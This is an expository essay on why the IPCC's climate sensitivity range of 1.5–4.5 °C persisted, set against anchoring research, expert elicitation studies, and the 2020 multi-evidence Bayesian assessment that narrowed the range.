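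*Beyond consensus* (van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen, 2010) blames the way governments set up the IPCC. In the late 1980s, studies contradicted one another about the causes and seriousness of climate change, and governments wanted a clear basis for an international agreement, so they asked a panel of scientists for a consensus. The paper argues that such panels tend to anchor on their earlier positions and to hide disagreement that policymakers would find useful. The IPCC does report dissenting views in its chapters, it says, but the summaries that policymakers read give little sense of them.

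They give an example from the Netherlands of how governments used this consensus. Over 20 years, members of the Dutch parliament from across the political spectrum asked about the uncertainties in climate science. The government kept answering that there were uncertainties but its policies rested on the IPCC's reports and the precautionary principle. A government that argues this way has an interest in reports that do not change much, but there is no sign that any government asked the IPCC to leave the sensitivity range alone.

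This is an interpretation of one history, and nobody can test it by rerunning that history with a differently organised IPCC. The unexplained return of the upper bound from 5.5 to 4.5 °C at Villach in 1985 probably fits the interpretation best. The 2007 assessment fits it less well, because the IPCC raised the lower bound when the evidence called for it, so scientists could move the range even if it was an anchoring device.

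### Anchoring in individual people

Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean something else, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have already seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the standard experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. The participant then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

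People can also anchor on their own half-finished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave secondary-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median answer was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

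People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, perhaps because they often start from a best estimate and don't move far enough away from it. In typical studies, ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it about 30% of the time.

Every panel after 1979 had seen the Charney range, and each was right to give it some weight because it summarised what a group of competent scientists had concluded. In the wheel experiment, by contrast, the number carried no information about Africa, so any influence it had was a mistake. Later panels may have given the Charney range too much weight, but that is much harder to demonstrate.

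An institution can also be anchored to a range when its members are not, and vice versa. A panel might keep publishing 1.5 to 4.5 °C even though most of its members privately prefer another range, because they cannot agree on a replacement or do not think the change is worth an argument. Or each member might sincerely believe in 1.5 to 4.5 °C after reading it many times, even though the panel would readily publish a different range if its members proposed one. Hiding the old range from people before they answer might help in the second case but not in the first.

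Individual researchers do not seem to have kept to the range in their own published work. Roe and Baker fitted their formula to distributions from a wide variety of studies and needed average values of *f* from 0.15 to 0.86, which correspond to sensitivities of about 1.4 and 8.6 °C. Hausfather also notes that many individual studies claimed to have narrowed the range. The numbers were much more stable in the assessments than in the research they reviewed.

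### Was the range roughly right?

The simplest explanation is that the Charney panel made a good estimate. By 2007 most of the newer evidence, from observations and past climates as well as models, was consistent with it, which would have been a good reason for a later panel to keep the range.

How much the agreement is worth depends on how independent the evidence was, and the models' agreement was less reassuring than it looked. *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity* (Huybers, 2010) examined 12 models from the 2007 assessment, whose results implied a 95% range of 2.1 to 5.5 °C. It found that models with stronger cloud feedbacks tended to have weaker feedbacks from water vapour, snow and ice. Removing this tendency widened the range to 1.9 to 8.0 °C. The offsetting might be a real feature of the climate, or it might have arisen because modellers adjusted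 their models until the results looked reasonable. In the second case, the models' agreement would partly reflect what modellers already expected.

This has happened in physics, where the measurements were much better. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared older published values of quantities such as the speed of light with later, more accurate ones. If physicists had estimated their errors correctly, the later value should seldom have been more than two standard deviations from the older one. It was that far away too often, so the physicists had been overconfident. Recommended values of the constants were given smaller and smaller errors, yet they often moved outside the limits that experts had given a few years before.

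*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac 2022) describes the case of the speed of light. In 1935 a team in California published a value of 299,774 kilometres per second, with an error of 6, from almost 3,000 observations. Measurements by other methods in 1937, 1940 and 1941 were within 3 kilometres per second of that value. Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence in 1942 and recommended 299,776, with an error of 4. The value accepted today is about 17 kilometres per second higher than Birge's, a difference of about four times his error.

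Looking back in 1957, Birge counted eight results from six investigators, who had used four completely different methods. The results agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors should have allowed. He thought this was because a new apparatus has many faults at first and gives results far from the accepted value, and the investigator corrects the faults one by one, stopping when the result gets close to that value. Investigators can produce this agreement without cheating if they search harder for mistakes when they dislike the answer.

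Birge had contributed to the problem himself. He had divided the California observations into good and bad ones and based the error of 6 on the good ones. Isaac points out that using all the observations would have given an error of about 13, which would have put today's value less than one and a half standard deviations away.

Part of the correction came from people who needed the speed of light for other work. British radar engineers guiding bombers in the Second World War found that Birge's value gave slightly wrong distances and that a higher value gave better ones. After the war, the American surveyor Carl Aslakson compared radar distances with distances measured on the ground. He checked his equipment and calculations for errors, and only as a last resort worked backwards to the speed of light. His answer was 299,792.4 km/s. He learned only afterwards that Mary Jane Camplair, in an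 analysis for the Army Map Service, had found a discrepancy that implied almost exactly the same value.

Climate scientists did not use sensitivity for a task like guiding bombers, where a wrong value would soon produce a noticeable error, so mistaken estimates could cluster for longer than they did in physics. That is a reason to be suspicious of a stable range. But the warning sign in physics was a stated error that had become too small, and the IPCC's range did not shrink for decades. It was wide enough that later estimates could differ without contradicting it.

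### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different things, and some of them can be checked against the assessments.

| What one would expect to see | If this was the cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The bottom of the range rises as knowledge improves, while the top stays put | Feedback arithmetic | Only in 2007, and the IPCC reversed it in 2013 |
| The range stays the same when the evidence behind it changes | Institutions | Yes, especially between 1985 and 2001 |
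| Experts who have not seen the range give different numbers | Individual anchoring | The assessments did not test this |
| Later estimates, made in new ways, fall inside the range | The range was roughly right | Yes, in 2020 and 2021 |

The feedback arithmetic best explains the top of the range after 2001. By then researchers had probability distributions for sensitivity, with long upper tails that the IPCC explained in physical terms. Roe and Baker's forecast was correct for the top of the range, which was still 4.5 °C in 2013. The bottom fell because estimates from recent warming disagreed with the others, a reason unrelated to Roe and Baker's argument.

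For the earlier assessments, the institutional explanation is more convincing. The mathematics of an upper tail does not easily explain the reversal at Villach or the 1990 authors' search for a compelling reason to change the range. The vague probabilities before 2007 also helped the range survive, because readers could not tell how much new evidence would prove it wrong.

The later estimates strongly suggest that the range was also roughly right. A major assessment in 2020 put sensitivity between 2.6 and 3.9 °C with 66% probability, RealClimate reports, or between 2.3 and 4.5 °C after allowing for other reasonable assumptions. Both ranges lie inside Charney's, as does the IPCC's 2021 range. The IPCC's best estimate is again 3 °C, close to the value the panel thought most probable in 1979. This one success doesn't show that the panel judged its uncertainty well, because a range with only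 a 50% chance of being right could easily pass a single trial, as could one with a 90% chance.

The events of 2013 count against the idea that the later estimates agreed because researchers stopped at 3 °C, as Birge's investigators had stopped at the accepted speed of light. Researchers who had obtained low values from the historical record published them, and the IPCC gave up its best estimate instead of explaining the conflict away. The familiar number could still have had some influence on the models or the experts' judgement.

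The range probably held for several reasons. It survived its first two decades largely because panels treated it as the default and did not say precisely what it meant. After that, the upper end survived because the evidence could not rule out high values. Throughout, the range was wide enough and close enough to the truth that no discovery forced anyone to abandon it. The evidence is weakest on whether individual experts were anchored to the range. Asking experts separately can show whether they privately disagreed with it, but they all already knew the published range by the time anyone did this.

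## What did climate experts say when asked one at a time?

In the mid-1990s, when the official range was still 1.5 to 4.5 °C, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University and David Keith questioned 16 American climate scientists separately. Each scientist gave a personal probability distribution and, unlike the members of an IPCC chapter team, did not have to agree with the others on one range. Morgan and Keith published the results in *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995).

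### How the interviews work

*Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, describes how researchers usually conduct such interviews. They often spend many months testing the questions, because experts may understand the same words differently. They choose people from all the relevant disciplines and schools of thought, and usually visit them in their offices, where the experts can look things up. They publish the experts' names but do not say who gave which answer. This reduces peer pressure, especially on experts who want to give an extreme value.

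The interviewer first asks for the highest and lowest possible values, since an expert who began with a best estimate might anchor on it. If an expert says that climate sensitivity cannot exceed 5 °C, the interviewer might ask how it could turn out to be 6 °C. If the expert can think of a way, the interviewer suggests raising the limit. They fill in the probabilities between the limits only after settling both.

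Some interviewers begin with general-knowledge questions to show experts how often their ranges miss the right answer. According to CCSP, this does little to reduce overconfidence, but asking how a more extreme value could occur can work quite well. Some experts also give much wider ranges when reminded to allow for surprises, even after the interviewer has asked for every possible value. So even in a careful interview, the questions help shape the range an expert gives.

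### Agreement on the famous number

All but one of Morgan and Keith's experts broadly agreed about climate sensitivity. They disagreed much more about a closely related quantity, the temperature difference between the equator and the poles.

Scientists had discussed climate sensitivity far more widely than the temperature difference, which could explain the contrast in two ways. They may have had better evidence about sensitivity, or they may have converged on a range they had all read many times, while no such familiar range existed for the temperature difference. The study cannot separate these explanations, but it comes closer than the IPCC's own reports to testing whether individual experts were anchored. Researchers studying AI risk could try something similar by asking experts about both the chance of catastrophe and a related quantity with no well-known estimate.

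The dissenter would have barely changed a group median. Yet CCSP notes that one outlying expert may be right and all the others wrong, because experts are not a random sample whose errors can be expected to cancel out. It therefore recommends working out what each expert's view would imply for a decision before combining the answers. Sometimes even a deep disagreement makes little difference to the policy.

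In 2005, Morgan, Keith and Peter Adams asked 24 leading specialists how strongly aerosols affect the Earth's energy balance. When the IPCC published its own 90% range in 2007, 13 of the specialists' 90% ranges extended clearly below it and seven extended above it. The low values mean that aerosols cool the Earth more strongly, which also allows for a higher climate sensitivity.

CCSP concludes that the IPCC may have been overconfident. The IPCC had two more years of research to draw on, and a group that pools its knowledge might reasonably be more certain than its members. But individuals usually give ranges that are too narrow, and more than half of these specialists still thought cooling could be stronger than the IPCC's range allowed.

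CCSP is less convincing when it contrasts the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity with the range of 1.0 to 9.2 °C that Andronova and Schlesinger obtained in a 2001 model study. Their range was a 90% interval, but the IPCC's had no defined probability at the time, so the two are not directly comparable.

### Fourteen experts in 2010

Morgan and Keith, working with Kirsten Zickfeld and David Frame, repeated the exercise after the IPCC raised its range to 2 to 4.5 °C. Scientific American's *How close are we to catastrophic climate change?* reports that they interviewed 14 leading climate scientists about three possible futures. The futures differed in how much the forcing would increase, so the scientists did not have to guess how much fuel people would burn.

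The experts still disagreed about how much warming to expect. Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) report in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* that, for a moderate increase in forcing, the experts' median estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C. Some of their interquartile ranges, which contain the middle half of each expert's probability, did not overlap. So for some pairs of experts, one saw at least a 75% chance that warming would exceed a particular amount, while the other saw at least a 75% chance that it would not.

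Ten of the 14 experts gave climate sensitivity a more than 17% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. Zickfeld and colleagues chose 17% because a range with a 66% chance of containing the true value leaves a 17% chance on each side if the remainder is split equally. By that standard, most of the experts thought 4.5 °C, the top of the IPCC's range, was too low.

However, the IPCC had not said that the remaining probability was split equally, and its evidence was weaker against high values than against low ones. An expert who gave a 25% chance to values above 4.5 °C and a 5% chance to values below 2 °C would have agreed with the "likely" range, but readers could not have learned about this uneven split from the range. In 2021, after further research, the IPCC lowered the top of the range to 4 °C, so these experts' private worries about high values were not necessarily better founded than the published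 range.

Most of the 14 experts expected another 20 years of research to reduce their own uncertainty only modestly. Eleven years later, the IPCC published a likely range 1.5 °C wide, down from 2.5 °C in 2007. If the experts' own uncertainty fell by a similar amount, they had been too pessimistic.

Interviewers can ask about the value of future research more formally. Suppose an expert now puts the chance of some event at 50%. The interviewer asks what probability the expert might give in five years, after seeing the new evidence. One expert might think 20% and 80% equally likely, while another might think the same of 45% and 55%. The first expects to learn much more from the research. Both pairs average 50%, as they should, because anyone who expected the evidence to raise their estimate on average ought to raise it now.

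Morgan and Keith used questions of this kind in 1995. CCSP warns that most people find such questions hard to think about, and advises against using them in public debates, where people easily confuse them with doubt about whether the probability itself is correct.

### Letting experts give two probabilities

An expert may know too little about an event to settle on one probability. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, therefore asked for a lower and an upper probability. They studied five possible tipping points, where a small amount of extra warming could cause a disproportionate change:

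- a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation
- the loss of most of Greenland's ice
- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- a dieback of at least half of the Amazon rainforest
- a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions in the Pacific

Fifty-two scientists completed a computer questionnaire between October 2005 and April 2006. They could choose which tipping points to comment on, and nine declined to give any probabilities. For each event, the other 43 first said whether it was more likely to happen than not. They then rejected verbal labels, such as "unlikely", that did not fit their beliefs, and gave cautious lower and upper bounds on its probability. Afterwards they saw the compiled results and could revise their answers.

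Kriegler and colleagues explain the two bounds in terms of betting. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet. A scientist with a lower probability of 20% and an upper probability of 70% would buy the ticket for up to 20 cents or sell one for at least 70 cents, but would refuse to do either at any price in between. Bounds of 0 and 100% mean complete ignorance.

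A third of the intervals covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 100%, and the scientists with the most expertise gave intervals that were no narrower. The experts also disagreed widely. Some expected more persistent El Niño conditions in a warmer world because the models that best simulated the tropical Pacific showed this. Others relied on comparisons of a larger set of models, which showed no consistent trend.

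Even so, for warming above 4 °C, most experts gave every one of the five events at least a 10% chance at the low end of their probability ranges. Kriegler and colleagues combined the answers of the most expert respondents to estimate the chance of triggering at least one of the events. They had no good way to decide whose judgement deserved more weight, so they compared the result from equal weights with the least favourable result from varying each expert's weight between zero and double its equal share.

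| Warming above the 2000 level | Answers with a lower probability of zero | Combined lower bound, equal weights | Combined lower bound, uncertain weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 °C | 71% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 to 4 °C | 33% | 36% | 16% |
| More than 4 °C | 10% | 69% | 56% |

The upper bounds were nearly all close to 100%, so the experts' answers put almost no limit on how high the risk might be. The lower bounds were more useful because they contradicted the idea that great uncertainty about a catastrophe must mean it is improbable.

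The scientists had volunteered, and those most worried about tipping points may have been more willing to take part. Asking about particular disasters can also make those disasters seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues thought that asking for a lower and an upper probability reduced this second problem, because an expert could express concern with a high upper bound and doubt with a lower bound of zero. The experts gave many lower bounds of zero for low warming, which suggests that they used this option.

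CCSP is sceptical of asking people how uncertain they are about a probability. In its view, a probability already expresses uncertainty, and no "true" probability exists for the expert to be wrong about. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 10% or 50% should bet like someone who says 30%. It makes an exception for single events. A specialist and a relative novice might both say 30%, and asking how much new information could change their answers would show that the specialist's figure is more secure.

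A scientist who refuses to buy or sell a bet at any price between 20 and 70 cents has no single betting price. Kriegler and colleagues agree that averaging over possible probabilities would produce one, so the average loses information that an interval keeps. Millner, Calel and colleagues, in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, question whether ordinary probabilities can capture what experts know about climate sensitivity. They suggest that single probabilities may understate how uncertain the experts are.

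### What a consensus left out about ice sheets

Ice sheets add to sea-level rise by melting and by sliding into the ocean. In the years before the 2007 IPCC assessment, satellite and other observations showed ice from Greenland and West Antarctica reaching the sea faster, but models could not represent the sliding well. The IPCC discussed the sliding but left it out of its model-based conclusions about Greenland's stability. For West Antarctica, it said existing models gave no quantitative information about how likely the ice sheet was to disintegrate.

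Hansen, whose model had supplied the top of Charney's range, argued in 2007 that the IPCC's projections of sea-level rise were too low. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (Hulme, 2022) recounts that Hansen thought the need for agreement had led the IPCC's authors to discount new and uncertain research on how ice sheets move. He blamed "scientific reticence", a reluctance among experts to explore the more extreme possibilities.

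Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues made a similar criticism that year in *The limits of consensus*. They were concerned about the tails of probability distributions, the unlikely outcomes that could do the most damage. They wrote that for governments, consensus was "no longer as critical" as "a full exploration of uncertainty". A coastal planner, for example, may need to know how high the sea could plausibly rise, even if scientists cannot agree on how likely that is.

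The 2007 assessment had a reasonable argument for caution, because any figure it gave for a poorly understood process might have looked more reliable than it was. But leaving the process out also affects the overall estimate. Readers who see only a range may assume it covers everything scientists consider plausible.

Experts questioned separately gave figures for this risk. In the study by Kriegler and colleagues, several gave upper probabilities as high as 90% for triggering the loss of Greenland's ice even under low warming, although one thought that people could probably still avoid it in 2200 however much the planet warmed. Many also gave high upper probabilities for West Antarctica, despite the lack of adequate models. The experts could consider recent observations and physical reasoning that no model yet included, but for the same reason nobody could check how they got from that evidence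 to a number.

Soon after the IPCC report, Keith and Shawn Marshall of the University of Calgary began asking leading glaciologists about sea-level rise. Keith told CCSP that the first eight answers suggested the IPCC had been even more overconfident about sea level than about aerosols. This fits Hansen's complaint, though eight early answers are not much evidence.

An elicitation's result can also depend heavily on how researchers process the answers. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published an elicitation on ice sheets in 2013. Other researchers later reanalysed its answers with a method that took more account of how far the experts agreed and was less sensitive to outliers. Their high-end estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise was 53 centimetres, considerably lower than the original. The original estimate depended partly on assumptions that the experts were never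 asked about, such as the shape and minimum of the probability distribution.

Bamber and a larger team tried to make the weighting less arbitrary in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They asked the same questions at separate workshops, including test questions about ice sheets and related subjects whose answers the researchers could find out. Experts got more weight if their stated uncertainty matched their record on the test questions and their ranges were narrow enough to be informative. The team reports that this usually gives more accurate and informative results than weighting everyone equally. CCSP notes that some decision scientists are not convinced by this kind of weighting. An expert who does well on questions with known answers may not be a good judge of an ice sheet collapse that nobody has observed.

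### The case for a common text

These studies do not show that the IPCC should stop seeking consensus. Hulme describes the argument for consensus, which is that if science works by common rules of evidence, competent people who examine the same evidence should agree, and a failure to agree may mean they have not tried hard enough. Agreement also lends authority to a report. When the IPCC began work in 1988, Bolin saw "chaos" in the public's understanding of climate science and wanted to bring some order to it.

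Unlike an interviewer, the members of a group can also find errors in one another's reasoning, point out studies that others have missed and explain in writing how the evidence supports the result. CCSP says that elicitation cannot replace this kind of careful review. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating interviews as a cheap alternative to doing the research.

The strength of this argument depends on how people reach agreement. Hulme cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts drew quite different conclusions from identical data, so sharing evidence does not by itself lead experts to agree. Pressure to agree can produce a premature consensus. The IPCC's rules allow dissenters to issue minority reports on its summaries for policymakers, but they rarely do.

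Observers disagree about whether an IPCC consensus contains only what nearly all the experts can accept or covers the full range of expert opinion. If one scientist considers 2 to 4 °C plausible and another considers 3 to 6 °C plausible, the consensus range would be 3 to 4 °C under the first interpretation and 2 to 6 °C under the second.

A consensus report can state disagreements. In 2013 the IPCC explained why it could not agree on a best estimate of climate sensitivity, and in 2021 it expressed low confidence about whether and how quickly Antarctic ice might add substantially to sea-level rise. The critics' case is therefore strongest against summaries that omit them.

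Experts who have never discussed a question may still have read the same papers and trusted the same models, so sixteen similar private answers are not necessarily sixteen independent pieces of evidence. When two experts disagree about the warming by 2050, an interviewer also cannot tell which one is right.

Morgan recommends that the IPCC ask its authors for their individual judgements before they start looking for a consensus. Comparing these judgements with the final text would help show whether a range had survived because the authors believed in it or because of the way they reached agreement.

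## What narrowed the range in 2020 and 2021, and has the new range held?

In March 2015 just over thirty climate scientists spent a week at Schloss Ringberg, a castle in Germany, discussing why estimates of climate sensitivity disagreed. Two years earlier the IPCC had lowered the bottom of its range to 1.5 °C because estimates from recent warming conflicted with the rest. According to *Ringberg15* (Stevens, Abe-Ouchi and colleagues, 2015), the IPCC's timetable had made it difficult to explain the conflict. The workshop's organisers wanted scientists to keep working on it in the years between IPCC assessments.

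The meeting's organizers invited people with very different views, including Nic Lewis, an independent researcher who had published low estimates. Bjorn Stevens, lead author of the meeting's paper, gave a talk on "some (not yet entirely convincing) reasons" for a sensitivity between 2 and 3.5 °C.

### Working backwards from extreme values

The participants asked what would have to be true for climate sensitivity to be below 2 °C or above 4 °C. They started with the feedbacks that don't involve clouds, which scientists understand fairly well. With those alone, the planet loses about 1.8 watts per square metre more for each degree of warming. Dividing a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre by 1.8 gives a sensitivity of about 2 °C. High clouds also rise as the air warms, which traps about 0.4 watts per square metre more per degree and raises the sensitivity to about 2.6 °C.

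The true value could be below 2 °C only if other changes in clouds cancelled the effect of the rising high clouds, or if clouds responded directly to carbon dioxide in a way that offset much of its forcing. The most plausible way for it to exceed 4 °C was for the low clouds over the oceans, which reflect sunlight, to dry out.

Changing one of the better-understood feedbacks did little to produce an extreme sensitivity. For example, it is hard to weaken the water vapour feedback by drying the air without also losing clouds, which adds warming. Most participants therefore thought only clouds could produce an extreme sensitivity. A few still thought 1.5 or 1.7 °C was possible, and some would not rule out 6 °C or more.

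Stevens, Steven Sherwood, Sandrine Bony and Mark Webb turned this approach into a published method in 2016. As Science of Doom's *Climate sensitivity Stevens et al 2016* (2017) explains, they listed the conditions necessary for a very low or very high sensitivity. If researchers can rule out one necessary condition, they can rule out the extreme value. The Charney panel had started from model results and added margins for error, which left later scientists with little to test. With the newer method, scientists can use satellite data to check a condition such as low clouds increasing as the ocean warms.

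The workshop also asked for a full assessment by 2019, forty years after Charney's. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), which had 25 authors, appeared a year late. It used three bodies of evidence and set out what would have to be wrong with each for the assessment's conclusions to be wrong.

| Evidence | For a sensitivity of about 1.5 °C or less | For a sensitivity above 4.5 °C |
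|---|---|---|
| How clouds and other feedbacks work | Low clouds, or some other type, strongly oppose warming | Clouds amplify warming more than satellites and detailed cloud simulations suggest |
| Warming since the 19th century | Aerosols have cooled the planet very little, or the oceans will warm much more unevenly than expected | Aerosols have cooled it about as much as is plausible, or ocean patterns have hidden an unusually large amount of warming |
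| Past climates | The last ice age was less cold, and a warm period 3 million years ago less warm, than the evidence indicates, or sensitivity changes greatly with the climate | Dust and ice sheets cooled the ice age much less than expected, or feedbacks were much weaker in cold climates |

A very low or very high climate sensitivity would require every condition in its column of the table to hold. The low value is harder to believe because it requires clouds to behave in a way that neither observations nor models support.

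### Why recent warming gave low estimates

Estimates from recent warming depend on how much the planet has warmed and on the net forcing, which is the forcing minus the heat still going into the oceans. In 2018 Lewis and Judith Curry used 0.8 °C of warming and a net forcing of 2.0 watts per square metre, which gave a sensitivity of 1.5 °C. Sherwood and colleagues used 1.03 °C and about 1.2 watts per square metre for a similar period, and got a median of 3.1 °C.

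Part of this difference came from aerosols. Sherwood and colleagues used a newer, more uncertain estimate in which aerosols had probably offset more of the greenhouse warming. With an aerosol estimate drawn from the 2013 IPCC report, their median would have been 2.5 °C.

They also corrected for where the ocean warmed. The change in heat escaping to space for each degree of global warming depends on which parts of the ocean warm most. Stevens and his co-authors named this the pattern effect in 2016. In the western tropical Pacific, warm water drives tall storms that carry heat high into the atmosphere, where it escapes to space more easily. The storms also stabilise the air over the cooler eastern Pacific, which helps low clouds form there and reflect sunlight. Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain that warming in the west therefore strongly limits further warming, much more than warming in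 the east, which can break up the low clouds.

Andrews and colleagues (2022) ran 14 atmospheric models with the sea temperatures observed since 1871. Until 1980, the feedbacks largely matched those in the same models' long-term warming experiments. After 1980, the western Pacific warmed more while the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled, and the feedbacks implied a much lower sensitivity. Most scientists expect the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean to catch up eventually, which would make the climate more sensitive than the recent record suggests.

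In the analysis by Sherwood and colleagues, a sensitivity of 2.5 °C fitted the historical record best before correcting for the pattern of warming. With a forcing of 4 watts for a doubling, the planet would lose an extra 1.6 watts for each degree of warming (4 ÷ 2.5). Six model experiments suggested that the pattern of warming accounted for about 0.5 watts of this, give or take 0.3. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 1.1 watts, so the corrected sensitivity is roughly 4 ÷ 1.1, or 3.6 °C.

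The same correction would raise Lewis and Curry's estimate of 1.5 °C only to about 1.9 °C, so the pattern effect alone could not have reconciled the lowest historical estimates with the other evidence. The new aerosol estimate and the higher figure for observed warming also mattered.

The correction is also open to dispute because climate models do not fully reproduce the observed pattern. Correcting for the pattern is right if it is a temporary fluctuation, but if it is partly a lasting response to carbon dioxide, the true sensitivity is closer to the uncorrected value. Sherwood and colleagues thought a temporary cause more likely but could not exclude a lasting one. *New paper suggests historical period estimates of climate sensitivity are not biased* (Lewis 2020) presents a study that rejected the part of the correction due to unusual natural variability in ocean temperatures. Thorsten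 Mauritsen, Lewis's co-author on that study, also co-wrote the 2020 assessment.

After the correction, the historical record was still strong evidence against low values of climate sensitivity but almost none against high ones. The conflict that had widened the range in 2013 was largely gone, and the lines of evidence overlapped enough to combine.

### Multiplying the evidence

To combine the evidence formally, which the IPCC had not managed in 2007, Sherwood and colleagues used Bayes' rule. It says how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. For a sensitivity *S* and evidence *E*, it is:

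*p*(*S* given *E*) = *p*(*E* given *S*) × *p*(*S*) ÷ *p*(*E*)

Here *p*(*S*) is the prior, the probability given to a value of *S* before considering the evidence. The likelihood, *p*(*E* given *S*), is the probability of seeing this evidence if that value were true. Dividing by *p*(*E*) makes the probabilities of all possible values add up to 100%.

They illustrate the rule with a medical test that is right 95% of the time, for a disease that 1% of those tested have. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 95 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 also test positive. Because the disease is rare, someone who tests positive has only a 16% chance of being ill, even though the test is usually right.

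When several pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihoods multiply. The table applies this to a sensitivity of 6 °C. A score of 1 would mean that no other value fits that evidence better. The two scores for past climates come from the assessment, and the others are approximations calculated from its simplified bell curves.

| Evidence | How well 6 °C fits |
|---|---|
| Feedback processes | 0.36 |
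| Warming since the 19th century | 0.77 |
| The last ice age | 0.35 |
| The warm period 3 million years ago | 0.40 |
| All four multiplied together | 0.04 |

None of the four pieces of evidence comes close to ruling out 6 °C by itself. But 6 °C fits all four together only about 4% as well as a value that scored 1 on each would, and 3 °C scores close to 1 on each. Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, provided their errors are unrelated.

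Combining two pieces of evidence can narrow the range even when they give different ranges. If one study shows that sensitivity is above 3 °C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4 °C, together they place it between 3 and 4 °C. Widening the range to cover both, as the IPCC did in 2013, is the right response if one of the estimates may be badly wrong, but it discards information if both are sound.

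Sherwood and colleagues estimated a slightly different quantity from the usual climate sensitivity. To simplify their calculations, they used the long-term warming implied by the climate's response in the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, scaled to one doubling. In models, the full equilibrium warming is on average about 6% higher.

### Choosing the prior

The prior still matters for climate sensitivity because the evidence is not overwhelming. People who want a neutral prior have at least two options.

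The baseline calculation used a prior that treated every strength of each feedback as equally likely. This favours low sensitivities, because sensitivity is the forcing divided by the total feedback. With a forcing of 4 watts, a sensitivity between 2 and 3 °C corresponds to feedbacks from 2 to 1.33 watts per degree, a span of 0.67. A sensitivity between 5 and 6 °C corresponds to a span of only 0.13. The prior therefore makes 2 to 3 °C five times as likely as 5 to 6 °C before any evidence is included.

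The alternative is to treat every sensitivity up to 20 °C as equally likely, as many earlier studies had done. Oddly, that prior also implies that individual feedbacks offset one another in advance, so learning about sea ice would change a scientist's beliefs about clouds even though nobody had observed a connection between them. Sherwood and colleagues saw no reason to assume this, so they used the flat prior on feedbacks for their main result and reported the result under the flat prior on sensitivity separately.

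Changing the prior moved the 66% range from 2.6–3.9 °C to 2.8–4.5 °C. The bottom rose by 0.2 °C and the top by 0.6 °C. The prior had more influence on the top because the evidence against high values was weaker than the evidence against low ones.

### Errors that the evidence might share

Multiplying likelihoods exaggerates certainty if the same mistake affects several of them. Suppose a thermometer has a typical error of 2 °C. Averaging its reading with one from an equally accurate instrument of a different kind reduces the typical error to 1.4 °C, but reading the same thermometer twice does not reduce it.

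Climate models were the most obvious source of shared mistakes, since the assessment used them to interpret all three bodies of evidence. Modellers might also have discarded models whose results looked wrong. To limit this problem, the assessment estimated the main feedbacks from satellite observations and detailed cloud simulations as well as from global models. It also avoided estimates of aerosol cooling inferred from the observed warming.

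Some shared errors cancel out. Aerosols have offset part of the recent greenhouse warming, whereas dust added to the cooling in the last ice age. If scientists have misjudged how strongly such particles cool the planet, the mistake would tend to push the sensitivity estimates from these two periods in opposite directions.

The ocean warming pattern was more worrying, because a mistake about it could bias the historical and process estimates in the same direction. When Sherwood and colleagues assumed that the two estimates shared this error, the 90% range based on them alone widened from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C, a fairly small change.

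They then removed whole bodies of evidence, as though each had turned out to be worthless, and tried distributions that allowed for more surprises.

| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| Every sensitivity equally likely beforehand | 2.8–4.5 °C | 2.4–5.7 °C |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 °C | 2.0–4.6 °C |
| Without the ice age | 2.6–4.1 °C | 2.3–5.1 °C |
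| Without feedback processes | 2.4–4.1 °C | 2.0–5.2 °C |
| Without feedback processes, every sensitivity equally likely beforehand | 2.8–5.2 °C | 2.3–6.9 °C |
| More room for surprises | 2.5–4.0 °C | 2.2–4.9 °C |

From these tests they concluded that the 66% range should lie within 2.3 to 4.5 °C. They left out the calculations without feedback processes, because using those would mean giving up much of what scientists know about how the climate works. That was a reasonable judgement, but someone who trusted the cloud research less could defend a higher upper limit.

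Errors that nobody has thought of are harder to test for. Sherwood and colleagues argued that an unknown feedback strong enough to matter should have left traces in the historical record or in past climates, unless a second surprise hid it. *Is Seeking Certainty in Climate Sensitivity Measures Counterproductive in the Context of Climate Emergency?* objects that Bayesian methods deal awkwardly with surprise. It also warns that a narrower range could encourage governments to do too little, which may cause irreversible harm, and recommends planning for a set of scenarios instead. Sherwood and colleagues partly agreed about the extremes, advising readers to rely more on the 66% range than on the tails, but they noted that the upper tail matters for judging overall risk.

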